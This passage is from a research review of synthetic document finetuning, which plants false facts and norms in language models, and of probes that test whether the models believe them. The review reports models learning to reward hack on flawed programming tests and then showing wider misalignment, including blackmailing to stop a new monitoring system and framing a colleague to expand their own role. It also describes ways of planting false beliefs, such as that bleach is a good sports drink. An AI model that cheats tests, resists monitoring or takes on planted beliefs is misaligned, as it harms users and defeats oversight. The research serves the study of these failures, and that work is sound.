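where $h$ is the hidden state at the last token of a statement, taken at layer 35. The numbers $w$ and $b$ come from training on 200 true and false statements about ordinary matters, such as whether a certain name belongs to a company or a plant. In effect, the probe finds one direction in the hidden states along which true and false statements differ.

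They then applied the probe to the implanted claims. An edit passed on a question only if the probe classified the new answer (450°F) as true and the original one (350°F) as false. Both prompting and SDF usually passed, except on the most egregious claims.

This test is hard to interpret because prompted models passed it but often dropped the same claims when challenged. The probe may detect which answer the model is about to defend, whether or not the model believes it. Or a prompt may change the model's beliefs for the length of a conversation. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that prompts sometimes appear to do this. If so, prompted models that drop a claim when challenged may have held an unstable belief rather than none.

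### A harder probe

The standard probe is trained only on ordinary statements, so it could miss a difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge that does not show up in those statements. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues trained what they call adversarial probes on implanted claims as well.

They used SDF to implant 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B, a smaller model, and added 20 topics with no implanted claims. They trained each probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. A probe could do well only if the difference it had learned between true and false claims also held for a new topic.

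The probes identified most of the false claims, but they failed on all five events dated after the end of the training data and on three of the five dated before it. Slocum and colleagues conclude that a linear probe cannot distinguish these highly plausible falsehoods from genuine knowledge.

The claims about events after the end of the training data are weak evidence for this, because nothing in the training data contradicted them. The model had no information about the Assad uprising, for example, so it could hardly represent the claim that the uprising failed as false. The three claims about earlier events are better evidence, since the model had presumably learned the truth about those events, but three claims are a small sample.

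### Detecting disbelief or detecting synthetic text

A probe may classify an implanted false claim as false because it detects traces of the generated documents' style, even if the model believes the claim. To check for this, Slocum and colleagues also implanted true claims using the same kind of documents. A probe that only recognized generated text would classify those true claims as false.

Leaving out the true claims helped the probes catch more of the false ones. Only two of the five events dated before the training cutoff still largely escaped detection. SDF therefore leaves traces that a probe can detect, and a capable model might in principle use them to work out which of its beliefs were implanted.

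The true claims do not remove every difference in style. Slocum and colleagues examined one adversarial probe with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks hidden states into features that people can often interpret. Some of the probe's features respond to conspiracy theories and false statements, as expected of a truth probe, but others respond to hypothetical scenarios or to whether something is normal or traditional. The generated documents contain far more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text does, so the probe may partly be detecting that a claim is unusual, and a model can find a claim surprising and still believe it.

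A probe can also fail for reasons unrelated to belief. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that SDF with three false facts made true and false statements harder to separate with a linear probe in Llama 3 models of 3 and 8 billion weights. If training blurs this distinction in general, a probe may fail to flag an implanted falsehood as false even though the model does not represent it as true. Slocum and colleagues partly guarded against this by checking that their probes still recognized genuine knowledge on topics outside their training set.

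Researchers could make the test more demanding by training the model itself, rather than a small classifier, to identify some of its implanted claims and then checking whether it can identify the rest. This would be harder to pass because a whole model can use differences that no single direction captures.

### Whether AlphaEdit had a fair test

AlphaEdit's poor results may be due partly to the format of the edits. Its designers intended it for single associations, and breaking a story into triples loses the connections between sentences. Slocum and colleagues tried many prompts for writing the edits and used the best one. They also generated many rewordings of each fact instead of one, but this did not consistently improve the results, which suggests that adding more edits of the same kind is not enough.

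Rewordings, however, only repeat the account, while SDF documents can also describe its consequences, such as how bakeries maintain ovens that run at 450°F. Finetuning on paraphrases alone did about as well as SDF on direct questions but much worse on indirect ones. Much of SDF's advantage may therefore come from what the documents contain rather than from how training changes the weights. ChainEdit made a similar gain on ordinary facts by inserting conclusions along with each edit. Testers could find out how much an SDF model infers for itself by removing from the documents every consequence they plan to ask about.

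The rank of the weight change does not explain the difference either. The study normally used LoRA with rank 64. When LoRA was limited to rank one, like ROME's change to its single matrix, SDF worked poorly after one pass through the documents but well after ten. LoRA still differs from ROME because it usually changes many matrices, but a low-rank change can evidently implant a claim if the training is varied and long enough.

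The appendix describes an update to the first weight matrix of an MLP, but Fang and colleagues designed AlphaEdit to change the second. Either the description is mistaken or the tests used a different version of the method.

The comparison supports using SDF, rather than converting the story into triples, to make a model act on a detailed false story. It does not show which method would produce deeper belief in an isolated fact, because the researchers always implanted whole stories.

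### Belief or role-play

Language models readily play roles, so a model trained with SDF might only be pretending to believe the claim. *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, raised this objection to an earlier set of SDF tests by Rowan Wang and colleagues. Its author told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend that honey spoils quickly and to answer all questions accordingly. The prompted model scored 100% on all four of the earlier belief tests, so those tests could not distinguish belief from pretence. It still scored at or near 100% when the author added a warning about false finetuning or stated the true fact.

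The post proposed testing claims that would be dangerous to act on, since a model that was only pretending to believe them might stop when a user was about to get hurt. It used the claim that bleach is a good sports drink, with questions from users who planned to drink it undiluted. If the SDF model believed the claim, it should have recommended the bleach, but no method scored above 20%, and instructing the model to pretend scored highest. A commenter who works on SDF replied that the model had not learned the claim well, perhaps because some of the documents contradicted it. The author also suspected that the model had been trained too little, so the result is weak evidence about what SDF does when it succeeds.

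*Believe It or Not* includes similar tests. A model told to pretend did well on ordinary questions but poorly when it also had to scrutinize its own reasoning. This conflicts with the honey result, where the warning made almost no difference, so the outcome may depend on how the instructions are worded. Results were clearer in the harm test, where a false answer would cause real harm. The pretending model gave up subtle claims and claims about past events much more often than the SDF model did.

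The researchers also trained a model on conversations in which the system prompt called the claim false and told the model to pretend it was true. When they removed that prompt, the model no longer asserted the claim. Training on false statements can thus teach a model to pretend without changing its ordinary answers. SDF did change those answers, so it seems to do something different.

These replies show that an SDF model differs from one that has been told to pretend, but the documents could still act as an implicit instruction to pretend. Smith and colleagues argue that determining what a finetuned model believes poses much the same problem as it does for other models.

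The objection that the model is only playing a role is less serious under the working definition of belief. A model that asserted a claim, reasoned from it and acted on it in every context would meet that definition, even if its behavior were called a role. The objection therefore matters only if the model drops the role in some contexts. With the inverse-cube law, the model dropped it when it had to criticize a text. The researchers found few such limits for the more plausible claims.

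### From isolated facts to other beliefs

In a summary of their work, Slocum and colleagues conclude that "genuine belief modification is tractable". Their evidence covers isolated factual claims, and they say normative beliefs and large systems of connected beliefs have yet to be tested.

*Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* (2026) describes models trained on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and excessive medical diagnosis. The training changed the models' attitudes when they were asked directly about those topics, but not their answers to loosely related questions or their behavior in other tasks. Finetuning on liberal or conservative conversations, however, did affect behavior in a separate task that measured gender bias.

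This seems to contradict the finding that SDF models use implanted claims in their work, but the beliefs differ in kind. A claim about oven temperature determines a number in a program, while a critical view of factory farming doesn't determine how to do most tasks, so even someone who holds it firmly may write the same code or summary as before. A fair test would need tasks in which the view clearly favors one choice, such as planning a menu for a user who has expressed no preference.

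A model can also pass tests of belief depth for an implanted norm but not be guided by that norm later. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) used SDF to implant a norm in a model. The model passed tests adapted from those of Slocum and colleagues, but further training still changed its behavior in ways they had hoped the norm would prevent.

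## Implanting norms with documents and training the model further

A norm can affect what someone learns from their own behavior. For example, a poker player who thinks bluffing is fair can bluff all evening without becoming less honest at work. Jose and Stastny tested whether a norm implanted in a language model would likewise affect what the model learned from further training.

### A norm that passed the tests of belief

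Their norm was about reward hacking, which means getting a high score on a training task by exploiting a flaw in it instead of doing the task. They generated about 56,000 documents set in a fictional world where developers welcome reward hacking because it shows them which tasks need repair. The documents totaled about 200 million tokens, ten times as much text as Slocum and colleagues used for each claim. The documents also gave reasons and examples, whereas a CounterMoral edit supplies only a new word or phrase.

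After training on an equal mix of these documents and ordinary web texts, Llama 3.3 70B endorsed the norm much more often than the original model did in tests adapted from those for belief depth. These tests included debates and warnings that its training had been false. Jose and Stastny also showed the model code that cheated on a test. The trained model judged this code more favorably than the original model did, whether they presented the code as its own work or as another model's.

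### Why the norm should have helped

Training a model to reward hack can also make it deceive users or undermine oversight in unrelated situations. This is a form of emergent misalignment, and developers can often prevent it with an inoculation prompt, an instruction during training that makes the unwanted behavior acceptable. In one such prompt, Jose and Stastny asked the model to reward hack because this helps developers understand their tasks, and called it "helpful, aligned behavior in this case". Models trained with such prompts still learned to reward hack, but afterward they behaved about as well as models that never learned to.

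*Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes using documents for the same purpose. It argues that a model has learned many possible characters, some more probable than others, and that training favors those that fit the rewarded behavior. In an invented example, the probabilities are 90% for an honest character, 8% for a malicious one and 2% for one that exploits flawed tasks but is otherwise good. If training rewards only exploits, it rules out the honest character, and the malicious one's probability rises to 8/(8 + 2), or 80%. If documents had first raised the good-but-exploiting character to 32% and lowered the honest one to 60%, the malicious character would end up at 8/(8 + 32), or 20%. The example shows how documents could change the outcome of later training without changing the training itself.

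The documents about reward hacking contained roughly the same message as the inoculation prompt. If the model believed them, cheating should not have made it misbehave more widely.

### What the further training did

Jose and Stastny trained the model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The tasks were 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. The prompt described two ways to cheat, one of which was to end the program before the tests could run. By the end of training, models that had learned to cheat did so almost every time.

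The researchers then averaged ten measures of misalignment into a score from 0 to 1. Eight came from simulated conversations, and the other two came from scenarios in which the model could use blackmail to stop a new monitoring system, or frame a colleague to expand its own role.

The four runs with the documents had misalignment scores of 0.37 to 0.55, and the five runs without them had scores of 0.25 to 0.36. If the documents had made no difference, there would have been a 1 in 126 chance (p = 0.008) that the document runs had the four highest scores. That is the smallest p-value possible with so few runs. The result is good evidence that the documents raised misalignment in this setup, but it gives only a rough idea of how much.

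Part of the difference existed before the model learned to cheat. Training on the documents alone raised the rate of misbehavior in the monitoring scenario, which the table omits, from about 0 to about 0.9. Jose and Stastny don't know why, and diluting the documents with more web text did not help.

| Model | Before reinforcement learning | After learning to cheat | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original Llama 3.3 70B | 0.265 | 0.298 | 0.033 |
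| Trained on the documents | 0.298 | 0.432 | 0.134 |

Learning to cheat raised the score about four times as much in the model trained on the documents. After training instead on repaired tasks, where cheating was impossible, this model scored only 0.334, so most of the increase seems to come from the cheating. The two inoculation prompts still reduced misalignment in this model, although one did so unreliably.

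### Adding an association and overriding one

For comparison, Jose and Stastny implanted a claim with no obvious basis in the model's earlier training. About 19,000 documents described a discovery that reward-hacking AI systems also tend to be consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes. One document was a museum label reporting a correlation of 0.89 between the two traits. After the model learned to reward hack through reinforcement learning, it gave consequentialist reasons much more often when answering ethical questions. Neither the documents nor the reinforcement learning had this effect alone.

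Documents can therefore influence what a model learns from later training. Jose and Stastny conclude that they can add a new association with documents but struggle to override an existing one, such as a link between reward hacking and general misbehavior. They acknowledge that this distinction is a simplification, because the documents in the main experiment also added a new association, between reward hacking and helpfulness. They suspect those documents also strengthened the old link.

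The choice of documents could also explain the failure. The published example document praises AI systems that report loopholes to developers rather than silently exploiting them. During reinforcement learning, the model exploited the tests without reporting anything. The prompt also said that developers try to make their tasks robust, which suggests that they don't want models to cheat. A model that had fully absorbed the documents could still have regarded the cheating it was learning as wrong. The model's approval of the cheating code counts against this explanation, but it expressed approval only when asked for its opinion.

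An earlier post by Jose, *How hard is it to inoculate against misalignment*, supports this concern about wording. In one case it describes, the only inoculation prompt that worked drew heavily on the prompt used to generate the training data. Documents about the two specific ways of cheating might likewise have worked better than documents that praised finding loopholes in general.

Jose and Stastny consider the small amount of training their most important limitation. They trained on 200 million tokens, while ordinary pretraining uses hundreds of billions or trillions, and they used LoRA instead of training all the weights. But more text does not reliably help. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026) added a new token to a model with 120 billion weights and trained it on documents saying that AIs may misbehave in contexts marked by that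 token. They then finetuned the model on harmful advice, with the token in every prompt, and tested it without the token. On questions unlike the advice, it misbehaved 17% of the time, compared with 41% for a model that had seen similar prompts but not the documents.

The token had no earlier meaning, so this result fits the view that new associations are easier to use. But when O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment, the rate was 19% with 300 million tokens of documents and 26% with 1.8 billion. The method also failed on a smaller model. Even with the 120-billion-weight model, saying that it was in "quarantine mode", without using the new token, raised the rate from 17% to 37%. Ordinary inoculation prompts worked at least as well overall.

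### Other experiments with documents about values

Several groups have trained models on documents about how AIs behave or should behave before training them as assistants. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch. When about 1% of the text described AIs making good choices in high-stakes situations, the models chose the misaligned option in 9% of test questions, compared with 45% without those documents. After further training as assistants, and with a prompt asking for good behavior, the rates were 9% with the documents and 34% without them. The documents did not prevent emergent misalignment, which is consistent with Jose and Stastny's results.

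OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* used documents from the same collection on a model similar to its o4-mini. One version was trained on documents about well-behaved AIs, another on documents about misbehaving AIs, and a third on neither. After reasoning training, the versions differed as expected on questions close to the documents. On more realistic tasks the differences mostly disappeared, and on one test the version trained on documents about misbehaving AIs did better than the one trained on documents about well-behaved AIs. Tice and colleagues also found that, after assistant training, a model trained on documents about misbehaving AIs was less misaligned than one given no extra documents.

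If documents with opposite messages have similar effects, the model's behavior probably doesn't depend on whether it believes either message. OpenAI suggests that both kinds of document may make alignment more salient to the model, which could help it learn good behavior in later training.

Li and colleagues tested training models on documents that explain certain values before finetuning them on examples of those values. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026), Baines, Bostock and colleagues re-tested the released models. Qwen2.5-32B scored 0.67 for misalignment before either kind of training, 0.48 after finetuning alone, and 0.03 after training on the documents and then finetuning. They also trained new versions in which 2% of the finetuning examples showed the opposite behavior. These scored 0.31 with the documents and 0.65 without them. When 20% of the examples showed the opposite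 behavior, even the model trained on the documents scored 0.67, the same as before either kind of training.

Another experiment by Li and colleagues resembles the test with consequentialism. Documents linked a liking for cream cheese with a value, such as support for America, and finetuning then taught the model to favor cream cheese. To see whether the combination had an effect of its own, Baines and colleagues calculated

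$$(T_{\text{both}} - T_{\text{finetuning}}) - (T_{\text{documents}} - T_{\text{neither}}),$$

where $T$ is how strongly a model expresses the value after each kind of training. A positive result means that the documents matter more when finetuning follows. Across six models and two values, the result was clearly positive in six of the 12 cases, marginally so in one and not clearly different from zero in five. New associations can therefore shape later training, but they do so inconsistently.

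The closest precedent for Jose and Stastny's main experiment is work by Khursheed and colleagues, who combined documents with conversations based on a constitution, a written set of values for the model. According to Jose and Stastny, adding the documents brought no improvement and led to more of the misbehavior that appears only under certain prompts.

### When later training contradicts the norm

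In another experiment, Baines and colleagues taught models an invented charter for assigning crews to trading voyages. The charter gives priority to crews with fewer recent voyages and ignores cost. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion weights, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, then finetuned it on 8,192 examples in which the crew favored by the charter was also the cheapest. When the charter later favored a crew that wasn't the cheapest, the model followed the charter in 90% of cases.

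They then repeated the finetuning after replacing 164 examples (2%) with ones in which the cheapest crew won despite the charter. The model followed the charter in only 13% of cases. In conversation, however, it still recalled the charter and endorsed it about as often as before, so a questionnaire would not have revealed the change.

The charter was new to the model, but that did not protect it. This limits what can be concluded from Jose and Stastny, who did not train on examples that contradicted their consequentialist documents. A new association may guide later training only where that training leaves a choice open.

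The charter was less fragile than the 2% figure suggests, because the other 98% of the examples fitted both rules and only those 164 showed which rule the model should follow. An employee who read a company charter and then saw managers choose the cheapest crew all 164 times might reasonably conclude that price came first. But that employee should then stop saying that the charter decides, whereas the model's answers still named the charter as the deciding rule.

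Chat training can also unintentionally weaken values that a model learned from documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, re-tested a 120-billion-weight model trained on documents about a constitution. Before chat training, it blackmailed someone in 0% of trials of one scenario, compared with 19% for a model not trained on the documents. After chat training with finetuning and reinforcement learning, the rates rose to 32.5% and 45%.

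### Whether later training is a fair test of belief

The working definition of belief doesn't require a belief to control how the model's weights change in later training. Reinforcement learning adjusts the weights to make rewarded outputs more likely, even if the model believes that cheating on a programming test implies nothing about blackmail.

Beliefs implanted with documents can also guide action without further training. Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026), in *Social Priors*, trained Qwen3-32B on documents that described users of AI assistants as exploitative. They then had it play a game that the documents did not mention. The model could send part of $10 to a partner, who received three times that amount and could return some of it. After seeing a long record of a partner returning little, the model sent an average of 8 cents to a person but $7.19 to a random device with the same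 record. It also attributed bad intentions to 78% of harmless requests, compared with at most 2% for models trained on other descriptions of users. A real distrust of people should produce both effects.

Jose and Stastny did not compare their implanted norm with one the model had already acquired in its original training. For example, Llama 3.3 70B presumably already treats bluffing in poker as acceptable. If training it to bluff made it deceptive elsewhere, the failure of the implanted norm would be weak evidence about whether that norm was a real belief. If the training had no such effect, the implanted norm would look shallower than an ordinary one.

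The result matters to developers in either case because they often train a model in several stages, and a norm that the model endorses after one stage may not have the intended effect on the next. To check whether it does, they have to continue the training and test the model's behavior again.

### Damage to unrelated beliefs

Distrust of strangers plausibly follows from reading that many people are exploitative, but documents can also change beliefs unrelated to their content. Nutter and colleagues found that SDF made models more likely to treat fictional things as real, which they call reality drift. Their documents gave a model one of four traits, such as concern for animal welfare or a habit of writing code that cheats on tests, and described invented companies and people as real.

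To measure the drift, they completed sentences such as "Is Harry Potter real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional". They also measured how decisive the model's preferences were, using

$$100 \times \text{average of } |2P(x \succ y) - 1|,$$

where $P(x \succ y)$ is the probability that the model prefers $x$ to $y$. A model that chose at random would score 0, and one that always made the same choice between any two things would score 100.

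| Qwen3-14B | Harry Potter is real | Tyrell Corporation (a film company's invention) is real | Decisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 1% | 3% | 65.3 |
| SDF on the finished chat model | 55% | 53% | 33.4 |
| Grafting | 25% | 18% | 44.5 |

The 55% may mean that the model became less able to tell real things from made-up ones, or less willing to call anything fictional, rather than that it came to believe in Harry Potter. SDF also blurred the line between real and made-up things in tests with truth probes, but mainly because real things scored as less real. Made-up things scored as only slightly more real. The usual locality tests in knowledge editing would probably miss this damage, because their questions cover subjects similar to the edited one.

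Grafting, the remedy that Nutter and colleagues propose, trains on the documents before the model has learned to be an assistant. If $\theta_{\text{base}}$ stands for the weights at that point, $\Delta$ for the change produced by the documents and $\theta_{\text{chat}}$ for the weights of the finished chat model, the grafted model is

$$\theta_{\text{chat}} + \Delta = \theta_{\text{base}} + \Delta + (\theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}).$$

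The researchers thus add the effects of the documents and of chat training separately, without repeating the chat training.

Grafted models, especially Llama 3.3 70B, sometimes show the intended trait less strongly, so a weaker edit could explain part of the reduced damage. To check this, Nutter and colleagues implanted five false facts in Qwen3-14B and stopped ordinary SDF once the model believed them about as strongly as the grafted model did. Decisiveness was then 33.1 with SDF and 60.1 with grafting, so the strength of the edit doesn't explain the difference.

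The researchers also reduced the drift by putting a tag before each document, a common precaution that both Slocum and colleagues and Jose and Stastny took. After ordinary SDF, the average probability that made-up things were real was 58.8% without the tag and 27.7% with it. The tag also weakened the trait that the documents were supposed to implant.

Grafting the constitution's documents onto the finished 120-billion-parameter model reduced the blackmail rate to 0.2%, compared with 32.5% for the model trained on them before its chat training. But the grafted model received no further training, so this result doesn't show that its values would survive it.

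Jose and Stastny applied SDF to a finished chat model, the procedure that caused the most damage in these tests. Some of the misalignment they found, including the jump in the monitoring scenario before any reinforcement learning, might therefore come from general damage instead of from the norm. They could check this by replacing their documents with equally long ones about an unrelated invented subject and then training the model to cheat in the same way.
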